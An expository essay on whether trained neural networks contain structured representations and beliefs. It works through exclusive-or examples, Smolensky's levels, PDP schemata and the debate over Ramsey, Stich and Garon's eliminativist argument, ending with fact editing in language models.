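# Whether the internal states of neural networks are structured representations, and which level of description is basic

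## What a trained network contains and what it means to reify it

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple numerical units joined by connections of different strengths. A training procedure adjusts these strengths until the network's outputs are correct. Because nobody writes the rules that turn inputs into outputs, anyone who wants to know how the network does its task has to study it after training. Such study finds regular patterns in the network's internal activity. For example, a network that pronounces English text shows one characteristic pattern for vowels and another for consonants.

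Researchers disagree about what such a pattern is. It may be a representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something and affects what the network does because it stands for that thing, or it may be a summary that helps the analyst but corresponds to no working part of the network. Psychologists and philosophers argued about this in the 1980s and 1990s in debates over connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with small networks of this kind. The dispute has returned with large language models because mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms inside trained networks, mostly explains a model by its representations.

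### Units, weights and training

Each unit holds a number, its activation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual way to calculate it. Each unit that feeds into the receiving unit contributes its own activation times the weight of the connection, and these contributions are added up. An activation function then modifies the sum, for instance by squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. Most networks also add a constant to each unit's sum, the bias, which makes the unit easier or harder to activate. Unit j takes the value a_j = f(w_1j a_1 + w_2j a_2 + … + b_j), where the a's are activations, the w's weights, b_j the bias and f the activation function.

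Input units encode the problem and output units encode the answer. Between them are hidden units, usually arranged in one or more layers. Training starts from random weights. For each example in a training set, the training procedure compares the network's output with the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. The standard way to find that direction is backpropagation, which works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Each weight then changes by −η ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small step size.

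The training set specifies what the output units should do, but not the hidden units. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, stressed that the computations hidden units perform are therefore a product of the learning itself. This is why researchers have something to discover in them. For a given input, the activations of a layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector. We can plot the vectors of a two-unit layer as points on a sheet of paper, and the same principle applies to a layer of a thousand units, which has a thousand dimensions. The layer's state space is the space of all its possible activation vectors, and most of the patterns in dispute concern how inputs are arranged there.

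### Structure that no single variable shows

Exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the four possible inputs are equally common, the output is 1 half the time whether the first bit is 0 or 1, and the same is true of the second bit. So neither bit alone helps predict the output, even though the two together determine it. A regularity like this, which appears only in combinations of variables, is called higher-order statistical structure.

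Clark and Thornton (1993), in *Trading Spaces*, built a theory of learning on cases like this. One of their training sets has six examples, each with two input numbers and a binary output. Given any single input value, the output is 1 with a frequency between 0.33 and 0.67. If the two inputs are replaced with the difference between them, the frequency becomes exactly 0 or 1 in every case. The regularity was already in the data, but it shows up in these frequencies only after the recoding. Clark and Thornton sorted all learning problems by whether they need such a recoding. Chater (1997), in *What is the type-1/type-2 distinction?*, rejected this division as ill-defined, partly because even the identity function fits neither class. The point about exclusive-or holds whether or not Chater is right, because its frequencies can be calculated directly.

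A single unit that takes in the two bits directly cannot compute exclusive-or. Suppose its weights are w1 and w2, its bias is b, and it comes on when its weighted sum plus bias exceeds zero. To come on when exactly one bit is 1, it needs w1 + b and w2 + b to be positive, which makes w1 + w2 + 2b positive. To stay off when the bits match, it needs b and w1 + w2 + b to be zero or less, which makes the same quantity zero or less. A network with two hidden units can compute the function, in more than one way. In the first design below, one hidden unit comes on when at least one bit is 1 (weights 1 and 1, bias −0.5) and the other only when both are (weights 1 and 1, bias −1.5); the output unit takes the first minus the second, with a bias of −0.5. In the second design, one hidden unit comes on when only the first bit is 1 and the other when only the second is, and the output unit comes on if either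 does. Both designs use hand-set weights and units that are either on or off, so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

| First bit | Second bit | Output | Hidden vector, first design | Hidden vector, second design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but their hidden layers differ. The first maps both inputs whose correct output is 1 to the same point in state space, so its hidden layer loses the information about which bit was on. The second keeps that information but merges the two inputs whose correct output is 0. A network's correct behaviour therefore doesn't show which inputs its hidden layer distinguishes.

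A network may perform well on its training cases without having found the rule behind them. Clark and Thornton reported that networks trained by standard backpropagation on 12 of the 16 cases of a parity problem (exclusive-or extended to more bits) typically learned those 12 quickly and well but got the four unseen cases wrong.

### The candidate levels

If a pattern in a network is a representation, it might belong to any of several levels of description. The first exclusive-or network is small enough to show them all.

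The weights are the lowest level, and they are all the network retains between one input and the next. Single units are the next level. One hidden unit is on when at least one input bit is 1, and the other is on when both are. Directions in state space, which are fixed weighted combinations of activations, are the level above units. For example, the first hidden unit's activation minus the second's equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, a distinction neither unit marks alone. A region is a set of points in state space with the same significance, such as all points where this difference exceeds 0.5. In this network the region adds little to the direction, but in larger networks a class of inputs may fill a cluster that no single direction captures.

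An algorithm describes the steps by which the network gets from input to output. This network can be described as finding "either" and removing "both", or as counting the ones and checking whether there is exactly one. Both accounts fit every weight and every state. The last candidates are beliefs, which are states with the content of a whole sentence ("the two bits differ") that take part in inference and action. Nobody would credit two hidden units with a belief, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, seriously considered whether somewhat larger networks have them, including the small Network A, which stores a handful of propositions.

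One of these levels may be basic, meaning that its items are the system's own representational units and the representations at other levels are built or derived from them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that the obvious parts of current networks, such as neurons and parameters, often don't correspond to meaningful roles. Many researchers now look for directions spread across many neurons. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition.

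### Vehicle, content and constituents

The same authors complain that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or computational state that carries it, from its content, which is what that state is about. In the first exclusive-or network, the vehicle would be the value of the difference between the hidden units, and the content would be that the bits differ.

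The causes within a network are vehicles, since one activation affects another through weights. Content adds a standard of correctness. Suppose someone sets the first network's hidden vector to (1, 0) while both input bits are 1, which changes the output to 1. If the hidden state has content, the network now misrepresents its input. Otherwise, only numbers have changed. A regular correspondence between state and input is compatible with either reading, so it cannot establish content by itself.

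Vehicles can also be local or distributed. In a local scheme, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed scheme, many units together stand for one thing, and each unit takes part in many representations. The vowels and consonants mentioned at the outset are a distributed example from NETtalk, a text-to-speech network of the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, NETtalk developed two patterns of activity across all its hidden units, one for vowels and one for consonants, rather than a dedicated unit for each.

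A representation is structured, in a further sense, if its constituents recur in other representations and make the same contribution there, as "cat" does in "cat food" and "black cat". Distributed representations need not be structured in this sense. Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, gives the example of networks that learn to read words aloud. In a model that Seidenberg and McClelland published in 1989, similar words evoke similar patterns, but one cannot divide a word's pattern into parts that recur whenever the same letters do. That model did poorly on invented words, while a 1993 successor by Plaut and McClelland did well on them. Plaut and McClelland credited a change in architecture, but they had also changed the coding so that each input unit stood for one letter group in one position and each output unit for one speech sound. Andrews thinks the new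 coding, which supplied shared constituents from the start, may explain all of the improvement, though she concedes that nobody had yet compared coding schemes with everything else held constant.

Nor does distribution rule structure out. Smolensky later devised tensor products, a method for combining distributed patterns so that the parts remain recoverable.

### Describing a pattern and reifying it

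To reify a pattern is to treat it as a real component of the system, with causes and effects of its own. The treatment of schemata in the 1986 *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes shows how much reifying a pattern adds to describing it. In the psychology of the 1970s, a schema was a stored data structure for a generic concept. A schema for kitchens would have slots for features such as furniture and size, with default values for whatever a person has not yet seen. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues proposed to get the same behaviour from a network that stores no such structure.

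Their simplest illustration has 16 units, each standing for one interpretation of one corner of a Necker cube, a line drawing that can be seen as facing either of two ways. Units with compatible interpretations excite each other, and units with incompatible ones inhibit each other. With weak input, the network settles into only two of its 2^16 (65,536) possible on-off states, one for each way of seeing the cube. With strong input, it occasionally reaches a third, an impossible cube with two front faces. The interpretation of the cube as left-facing is a stable state of the entire network, and no single unit stands for it.

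For schemata proper the authors asked two people to imagine offices, kitchens and three other kinds of room and to say which of 40 descriptors applied, from "bathtub" to "typewriter". This gave 80 room descriptions. They then calculated the weight between every two descriptors:

w_ij = −ln [ P(x_i = 0, x_j = 1) P(x_i = 1, x_j = 0) / ( P(x_i = 1, x_j = 1) P(x_i = 0, x_j = 0) ) ]

The weight between two units is positive if their descriptors tend to be present or absent together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent. The oven and refrigerator units therefore excite each other, and a kitchen schema is the group of units that tend to be active together.

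These weights record facts about pairs of units. For two bits and their exclusive-or, the formula sets all three weights to zero, so a network of this type would retain nothing of the exclusive-or rule. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that some computations require hidden units, which the room network lacks.

We can describe the room network by saying that its units for oven, stove and refrigerator become active together. Reifying that pattern means also claiming that the network contains a kitchen schema, that this schema activates the refrigerator unit, that it is still there while the network processes bedrooms, and that it could in principle be removed without affecting the other schemata. Rumelhart and colleagues rejected these further claims. "Schemata are not things," they wrote, and the network stores only connection strengths that can generate schema-like states when needed.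 The network does not acquire a particular schema at any specific moment during learning.

They still saw a use for talk of schemata, as an approximation to the more exact description in terms of units and weights. The approximation is better when a coalition of units is tightly connected than when it is loose. They recognized that their own units could be analyzed in the same way. The room network has a unit for "television" because they put one there, but in a more realistic network they would expect a television to be a pattern over many units too.

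The psychologist Latimer drew a stronger conclusion from such work. He argued that computational models show the schema to be redundant, since there are only sets of features at the level of the program. Andrews objects that this replaces one reification with another. She regards a cognitive model as a metaphor for what people do, and argues that running on a computer does not make its units more real than the psychologist's schema. The objection is sound for models of people. It is weaker when the trained network is itself the object of study, because its units and weights are then the actual mechanism. Even in that case, Andrews can still draw on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between an algorithm and the details of its implementation, since finding those details does not mean there is no algorithm.

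### Smolensky's three levels

Smolensky's 1988 article generalizes the relation between such descriptions by distinguishing three levels. A conceptual-level description uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, such as the words "go" and "went". A subconceptual-level description uses the activations of individual units, which correspond to much finer features. In a well-known network for English past tenses, "go" is a large pattern over features such as roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness. The neural level is lower still and describes the brain. Smolensky warned against mistaking connectionist networks for neural models because, among other differences, their units have no location in space and exchange only one type of signal, whereas neurons exchange many.

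He hypothesizes that a complete, formal and precise account of intuitive processing exists only at the subconceptual level. Anything with the meaning of a conscious concept is a complex pattern over many units, and a conceptual-level account of how these patterns interact will be incomplete, qualitative or approximate. He reached this view because units perform only simple operations, so the complexity has to be in the meanings, whereas a conventional symbolic program performs arbitrarily complex operations on symbols with simple meanings.

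A conceptual description should closely approximate deliberate rule-following, such as a novice's in physics, but only roughly approximate an expert's intuition. Smolensky compared the subconceptual and conceptual levels to quantum and classical mechanics.

Smolensky said he was formulating this position, not arguing for its truth, so it is a hypothesis about human thought. For a trained network, part of it is true by construction, because units and weights are exactly what the computer calculates. But an exact level need not be the basic one. A full list of activations perfectly predicts the behavior of the first exclusive-or network, yet neither hidden unit alone represents "the bits differ". An approximate description may also pick out something real. Smolensky compares the relation between the levels to thermodynamics, where temperature is real even though the laws rest on the mechanics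 of molecules.

### Three verdicts

A pattern reported in a network may be a real representation, a useful description, or a mistake. It is a real representation if it is a vehicle with a content and the network's further processing depends on it in a way that fits that content. It is a useful description if it summarises or predicts what the network does but is not one of the network's own representations. Rumelhart and colleagues put schemata in this second category. It is a mistake if the network has no such state. For example, the first exclusive-or network has no hidden state for "the first bit was the one that was on", so an analysis that reported one would be wrong.

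The third verdict is easy to reach too quickly, because a thing can exist without being on the list of basic parts. Ramsey and colleagues explain the difference with cases from the history of science. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. They later adopted a theory that had no role for phlogiston and concluded that it doesn't exist, which is a case of elimination. Genes, by contrast, survived a change of theory by reduction to something more fundamental, when biologists found that they are sequences of nucleotide bases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* credits Steven Savitt, in 1974, with the terms "ontologically radical" for a theory change that drops the old entities and "ontologically conservative" for one that keeps or reduces them.

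Showing that the old theory was badly wrong is not enough for elimination. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody thinks Copernicus proved that they don't exist. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a similar point against hasty conclusions from connectionism: tables and chairs exist even though quantum physics does nothing to vindicate them. Elimination also depends on whether the new theory contains anything that could be identified with the old entity. For "the bits differ" in the first exclusive-or network, it plainly contains a direction in state space that could be. For a schema, the answer depends on how cohesive its coalition of units is. Ramsey and colleagues admit that philosophy of science has no general rule for such cases, and they call the decision a "judgment call". In their view, elimination is plausible if the new entities seem deeply and fundamentally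 different from the old, but that difference is not easy to measure.

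## The cost of refusing: from distributed networks to eliminativism

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network that stores propositions, and found nothing in it that they were willing to treat as the representation of any single proposition. They argued that if networks of this kind give the right account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist, any more than phlogiston does. This conclusion is a form of eliminativism, the view that some class of supposed entities does not exist.

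In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's 1988 article, Stich had already suggested that the project might have far more revolutionary consequences than Smolensky thought. The 1990 paper defends only the conditional claim that if human memory works like its networks, people have no beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues thought it too early to tell whether memory does work that way. Anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can therefore accept the argument and conclude that the networks are the wrong model of people. For that reason, Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn, two leading critics of connectionism, to welcome the argument.

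The claim covers networks that meet three conditions. They spread information over many weights and biases, without storing each proposition in a separate place. Their individual hidden units do not stand for anything we could easily put into words. And their builders offer them as theories of how people think that compete with other psychological theories, not as accounts of how the brain carries out a process another theory describes. The last condition matters because descriptions at different levels need not compete. Ramsey and colleagues compare the change they have in mind to the replacement of caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, by the motion of molecules. Both were theories of what heat is, so accepting the second meant giving up caloric.

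The last condition does not apply when the trained network is itself the object of study. Researchers can ask whether a language model has states that work as beliefs are supposed to work without first deciding whether the model resembles a person.

### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues take the standard that beliefs must meet in their argument from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, which they treat as a theory. They hold that this theory includes propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help cause other beliefs and behaviour.

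A state is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it by itself. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues accept that he could not have had this belief without knowing about cars and refrigerators, and that new beliefs often bring others with them. But they argue that, on the common-sense view, a person who has the necessary background beliefs can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same.

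A state is semantically interpretable if it has content, and everyday generalisations depend on content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. Ramsey and colleagues infer that common sense treats "believes that there is a dog nearby" as a projectable predicate. Such a predicate picks out a real kind, so what we learn about some members lets us predict how others will behave.

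The example of Inspector Clouseau illustrates the causal part. A butler has told Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about which belief he used. He may have used only the belief about the train, even though he has held the one about the hotel for years, or only the one about the hotel, or both.

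Many older models of memory satisfy this standard. In a semantic network of the type Collins and Quillian developed around 1970, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node and leave the others alone. One can also check which nodes a search activated, and the search may end without reaching the node for "Cats have paws".

### Networks A and B

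Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to illustrate a memory without such nodes. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs encode a subject (dogs, cats or fish) and the other eight encode a predicate such as "have fur". They trained it by backpropagation on 16 propositions, 10 true and 6 false, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

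| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | true | true | true | true | false | false | not trained |
| Cats | true | true | true | not trained; network's answer: true | not trained; network's answer: false | false | false |
| Fish | not trained | not trained | false | false | true | true | true |

As the table shows, the network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set. Ramsey and colleagues mention these two cases in reply to critics who said that such networks cannot generalise.

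If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, as is usual, Network A has 68 weights and 5 biases. Each of these 73 numbers affects many answers, and each answer depends on many of them. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no distinct part or state of the network represents any one proposition. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of "Dogs have fur" played a causal role when the network answered a question about cats.

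They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the two memories would differ by one extra node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and the differences do not correspond to the added proposition. They reach their second conclusion by imagining many more such networks, each trained on a few propositions more or fewer. All would store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues claim that the networks would share no projectable feature that a connectionist could describe. By common sense, everyone who believes that dogs have fur belongs to one kind, but they say that for the connectionist the corresponding networks are just a "chaotically disjunctive set".

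The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random weights could also end up with widespread differences. To isolate the effect of the added proposition, one would have to start both networks from the same weights or continue training the finished Network A with the new proposition included, and Ramsey and colleagues describe neither control.

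The second conclusion also needs qualifying, because networks that store "Dogs have fur" do share a feature that we can state in connectionist terms. Their weights and biases all belong to the set of values that produce an output above 0.9 when the input is the code for that proposition. This definition is precise, but it only restates the behaviour. Membership in the set would be interesting if it also predicted something else, such as how a network generalises or which answers it loses when damaged.

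### A combination that the network had to learn

Four of the propositions in the training set have the structure of exclusive-or. "Dogs have fleas" and "Fish have fins" are true, while "Fish have fleas" and "Dogs have fins" are false. Suppose Network A had no hidden units. Since subject and predicate occupy separate inputs, the weighted sum at the output would be a score for the subject plus a score for the predicate. Write D and F for the scores of dogs and fish, l and n for those of fleas and fins, and t for the value that separates true from false. The four propositions then require:

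D + l > t

F + n > t

F + l < t

D + n < t

These requirements conflict, as they did for the single exclusive-or unit, because the first two make D + F + l + n greater than 2t and the last two make it less. So the hidden units must respond to combinations of subject and predicate. The training set contains five more groups of four propositions with this structure.

One simple rule covers all sixteen propositions in the training set. Dogs and cats form one group with fur, paws, fleas and legs, and fish form another with scales, fins and gills. A proposition in the set is true exactly when its subject and predicate belong to the same group. The rule also matches the network's answers for the two untrained propositions about cats. A hidden state that marks whether subject and predicate match is therefore a candidate for reifying, although nothing so far shows that Network A has one. Its four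 hidden units could have learned a more piecemeal set of combinations that happens to give the same answers.

The input codes make the rule easy to learn. The third input unit is on for fish and off for dogs and cats. Each of the four mammal predicates turns on four or six of the eight predicate units, while each of the three fish predicates turns on two. Some of the network's success at generalising may therefore come from how its designers coded the propositions.

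With these codes, two on-off hidden units with hand-set weights can do the whole task. Let f be the third input (1 for fish and 0 otherwise) and k the number of predicate units that are on. The first hidden unit comes on when k − 10f − 3 > 0, which happens when a mammal has a mammal predicate. The second comes on when 10f − k − 7 > 0, which happens when a fish has a fish predicate. The output unit comes on if either hidden unit does. This network answers all sixteen questions correctly, and it has no part devoted to the fur of dogs or the fins of fish.

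The network can also learn that fish have eggs. The code for "have eggs" turns on three predicate units, so the second hidden unit receives 10 − 3 − 7 = 0 and stays off. Raising that unit's bias from −7 to −6.5 makes the answer true. Of the 24 combinations of three subjects and eight predicates, no other answer changes. Changing this one number adds exactly one proposition, but the new bias does not represent that proposition, because it affects the hidden unit's response to every input.

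This example is not a counterexample to Ramsey and colleagues, because we can easily say what each of its hidden units stands for, which violates their second condition. But it does show that a network can have one part of propositional modularity without another, since it can gain a single proposition without having a separate state for that proposition that could be active on one occasion and idle on another.

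### Three places to look for beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues answer critics who think that Network A contains beliefs after all. One suggestion is that the network has a discrete code that nobody has noticed. A word processor, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that someone who looked at the memory without knowing the system could not find the sentence. The computer can still erase that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a network might contain a hidden code like this and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. But they reply that the critic has to show that such a code is likely, not merely possible.

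That was a reasonable answer in 1990, but it makes their conclusion depend on how well anyone has looked for a pattern. Failing to find one in the weights of Network A is weak evidence that none exists. The groupings of subjects and predicates are also easy to miss until one lays out the sixteen propositions in a table.

The critic could instead identify beliefs with activation patterns. For the input "Dogs have fur", the hidden units of Network A take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), which is one point in a four-dimensional state space. Each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. A network has only one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for a given proposition only while that proposition is its input.

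The objection works against treating activation patterns as standing beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, but it leaves open whether an activation pattern represents something while it lasts. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, proposes that a network's standing beliefs may depend on its weights and training history, while its occurrent beliefs, those at work at a given moment, may depend on its current hidden activations. She sees no reason to demand one account for both. She points out that theories on which beliefs are stored as sentences also treat most standing beliefs as dispositions, because nobody has room to store a separate sentence for everything they believe.

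The third suggestion is that the belief that dogs have fur is the network's disposition to reach a certain point in state space when it receives that proposition. A disposition is an enduring state, as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept this but deny that the network's dispositions are discrete. The same weights produce all of them, so we cannot say that one was active in a particular episode while another was not. Clouseau's belief about the train can be active without his belief about the hotel, and in their view nothing in Network A corresponds to this difference.

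That description fits Network A reasonably well, but the network is a poor test case for such a difference. Clouseau reaches a new conclusion from things he already believes, whereas Network A takes in one proposition and produces one number in a single pass. It never uses one stored proposition as a premise for another, so the question of which premise it used cannot arise. A fair test would need a network that draws conclusions from stored information and has several pieces of it, any one of which would be enough to support the conclusion.

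Critics also doubted that the small networks could grow to hold thousands of propositions, or could explain how Henry learns where the keys are from being told once, since a network needs extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues say that connectionists could offer some response to each doubt, but that their own argument does not need one. If networks like theirs are bad models of memory, the "if" part of their conditional is false and the conditional stands. This is logically correct, but it means the argument gives no reason to doubt that people have beliefs until someone shows that human memory works this way.

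### Spread out and still separable

Egan finds a gap in an early step of the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. They start from the premise that the network has no discrete, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions, and infer that the representation of a particular proposition plays no causal role in the network's computation. This follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to have effects. Ramsey and colleagues never argue for that assumption, and the connectionist literature treats distributed representations as having effects.

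She adds that the conclusion would not follow even if connectionist theory had no use for the states that realise beliefs, because a single unit in one science may be an arbitrary jumble in a lower-level science. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which plays a distinct causal role in molecular genetics even if the chemical structure that realises it has no special significance for biochemists. The example is not ideal, because biochemists know exactly which small change in the gene causes the disease. But the general point does not depend on the example, and it changes the question from whether beliefs are discrete in the weights to whether they are discrete in the theory that mentions them.

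Ramsey and colleagues could answer that someone still has to explain how tangled weights give rise to separable beliefs. Forster and Saidel (1994) tried to do this in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They took the argument to assume that when a set of units and connections is active, every representation it encodes must be active too, and they offered a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Such a counterexample succeeds only if the same feature is both distributed and separable, because a network in which some features are separable and others are distributed would not refute the original argument.

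*The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks* (Haybron 2000) defends explaining what a network does by citing some of its stored data and not the rest. Haybron argues that any difficulty with such explanations comes from superposition, not distribution. Storage is distributed when each item occupies many places, and superposed when many items occupy the same places. The word processor's memory is distributed but not superposed. Each address holds part of only one sentence, so the computer can erase a sentence without affecting the others. Network A's weights are both distributed and superposed.

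Yet even superposed items can be separable, as a small calculation shows. Take one output unit with two inputs and no bias, whose output is simply its weighted sum. It has to produce 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1). The weights (2, 1) do this, and they are the sum of two components:

(2, 1) = (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

The component (1.5, 1.5) produces 3 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the input (1, −1). The component (0.5, −0.5) produces 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1). Each item is stored across both weights, but subtracting (0.5, −0.5) deletes one item and leaves the other unchanged. The causal question also has a definite answer, since the component for the other item contributes zero when the unit processes (1, 1).

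The separation is this clean because the two inputs are orthogonal. Network A's inputs are not all orthogonal, since the codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws", for instance, share six active units. Its hidden units also apply a nonlinear activation function, so the contributions of different items do not add up at the output. The calculation therefore refutes only the general claim that it can never make sense to ask which of many items sharing the same weights had an effect, and does not uncover a hidden code in Network A.

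### Beliefs as facts about the whole organism

The philosopher Andy Clark, who wrote *Trading Spaces* with Thornton, defends beliefs in *Beyond Eliminativism* by denying that they have to be parts of the machinery. He argues that a good higher-level description may group physically different mechanisms together, and that talk of beliefs can do this even if it picks out no discrete states in anyone's head. This bears on the claim that networks storing "Dogs have fur" form a chaotic set, because they may have nothing in common at the level of weights and still belong together when we explain what they do. Clark also speculates that people may be mixed systems, which create symbols to stand for sets of their own distributed patterns. If so, the networks of Ramsey and colleagues would be incomplete models of people, and the eliminativist would be wrong about the premise as well as the inference.

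Clark goes further in *Dealing in Futures*, arguing that to say someone believes the film starts at ten is to describe that person's overall knowledge and likely behaviour. The internal basis may be scattered and even conflicting pieces of information in different subsystems. In his view, the whole organism in its surroundings carries the content of the belief, and it is a mistake to look for a sub-state that does. He compares folk psychology to a thermometer, which does not reveal what illness someone has and is not meant to.

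Clark's main opponents here are Paul and Patricia Churchland, who have long argued that neuroscience will replace folk psychology. Clark quotes Paul Churchland as arguing that folk psychology is false because neuroscience will probably find nothing in the head that "answers to the structure of individual beliefs and desires". Clark replies that once we stop expecting each belief or desire to correspond to something in one place in the head, nobody has a clear idea of what it would be like to discover that nothing corresponds to them.

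Clark reports Churchland's reply that moving a theory to a higher level does not protect it from elimination. If a way of talking only had to get a few large-scale properties right, we could also save alchemy, or the theory that the planets ride on nested crystal spheres. This is a good objection to anyone who says that useful predictions are enough. Clark answers that his view also makes demands on what goes on inside a person. If someone turned out to be a giant look-up table, with a stored response for every possible sequence of inputs, their actions would not draw on memories of earlier experience, and we might reasonably stop attributing beliefs to them. Folk psychology can therefore fail on internal evidence, but the absence of sentences in the head is not enough to make it fail.

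This reply readmits causes, so it raises the question about Clouseau again. If an action has to draw on stored information, one can ask which information it drew on. Clark answered with a counterfactual test, under which a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would still have called without the belief that cats have fur. The test does not require a discrete state for either belief.

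In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replies that the test gives the wrong answer when a person has a second sufficient reason. Suppose that Clouseau used only his belief about the train, but that without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. It is then false that he would not have drawn the conclusion without the belief about the train, even though that belief caused him to draw it. Such cases are common, because people often have several sufficient reasons for what they think or do. The objection defeats the simple form of the test, but it does not show that every test must fail, since one can also examine the process that led to the outcome. In the two-weight example, one can calculate how much each item contributed on a given occasion.

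### What common sense is committed to

Much of this dispute depends on what folk psychology implies about the inside of the head. Bogdan (2015), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, poses a dilemma for Ramsey and colleagues. On a weak reading, propositional modularity requires only that some mechanism implements beliefs. Common sense may well include that claim, but no discovery about networks could refute it. On a strong reading, the mechanism must have a separate part for each belief. Discoveries about networks could refute that claim, but Bogdan sees no good evidence that common sense includes it.

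Bogdan thinks the strong reading has to be even stronger. A sentence in the head has its effects because of its parts and their arrangement, so a theory that treats each belief as an unanalysed unit cannot explain how beliefs cause anything. The eliminativist should therefore attribute to common sense a full theory of internal syntax, which makes the attribution even less plausible. Introspection does not support the attribution either. Bogdan reports that his own spontaneous thinking seems loose and disorderly, and jokes that connectionism would win easily if this were evidence about mental architecture.

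Egan supports a similar view with findings from psychology. Children can attribute beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about how the brain realises them. Adults agree closely on who believes what, even though they disagree or know nothing about what beliefs are made of. On Egan's view, which she calls minimalism, folk psychology requires only that beliefs be internal states with contents and effects. It could still be false of something. A robot whose every movement Martian scientists controlled from a distance would have no beliefs of its own, however human its behaviour looked. Because such cases are so far-fetched, minimalism makes beliefs very hard to eliminate.

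Clark's requirements were stricter than Egan's. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a later book by Clark, Stich (1994) describes two conditions that Clark added. Anyone who has a concept must be able to judge that they have misapplied it in the past, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich objects that his cat probably fails the first condition, and that his family would vigorously deny that the cat has no beliefs. More broadly, he complains that all parties, himself included, had been asserting what ordinary people think without doing the empirical work needed to settle it.

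By then Stich doubted that settling the question would help. Clark and Smolensky had both defended belief, and Stich and Ted Warfield wrote a joint reply to them, which Stich cites for his doubt that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them. In his response to Clark's counterfactual test, he gives a reason for this doubt. Even if folk psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, concluding that there are none requires a theory of reference. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything the theory says, then small errors eliminate almost anything, including most of what current science talks about. If a word keeps its referent however wrong the theory is, then phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had assumed that the right account lies somewhere in between. Stich came to think that no account is right for cases like these, so "beliefs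 do not exist" is probably neither true nor false.

This is a striking retreat by one of the argument's authors, but only from its last step. Whether Network A has separable states for separate propositions depends on its weights and activations, not on what the word "belief" refers to.

### Changing one fact in a language model

Today's language models allow a more direct test of discreteness than comparing two networks trained separately. Researchers can adjust some of a trained model's weights to change its answer about one fact, such as the city in which a landmark stands, and then measure what else has changed. The hand-set network above is a small example, where changing one bias altered one of 24 answers.

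A good test has to separate the changes that should accompany an edit from those that should not. The new answer should appear however the question is worded; otherwise, the edit has altered a response to a phrase rather than a stored fact. A person who learns that the landmark is in another city should also revise their beliefs about which country it is in. Similarly, Egan points out that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he no longer believes that he unplugged something. Answers about unrelated matters should stay the same. Propositional modularity predicts that such edits are possible, but not that each will change only one sentence.

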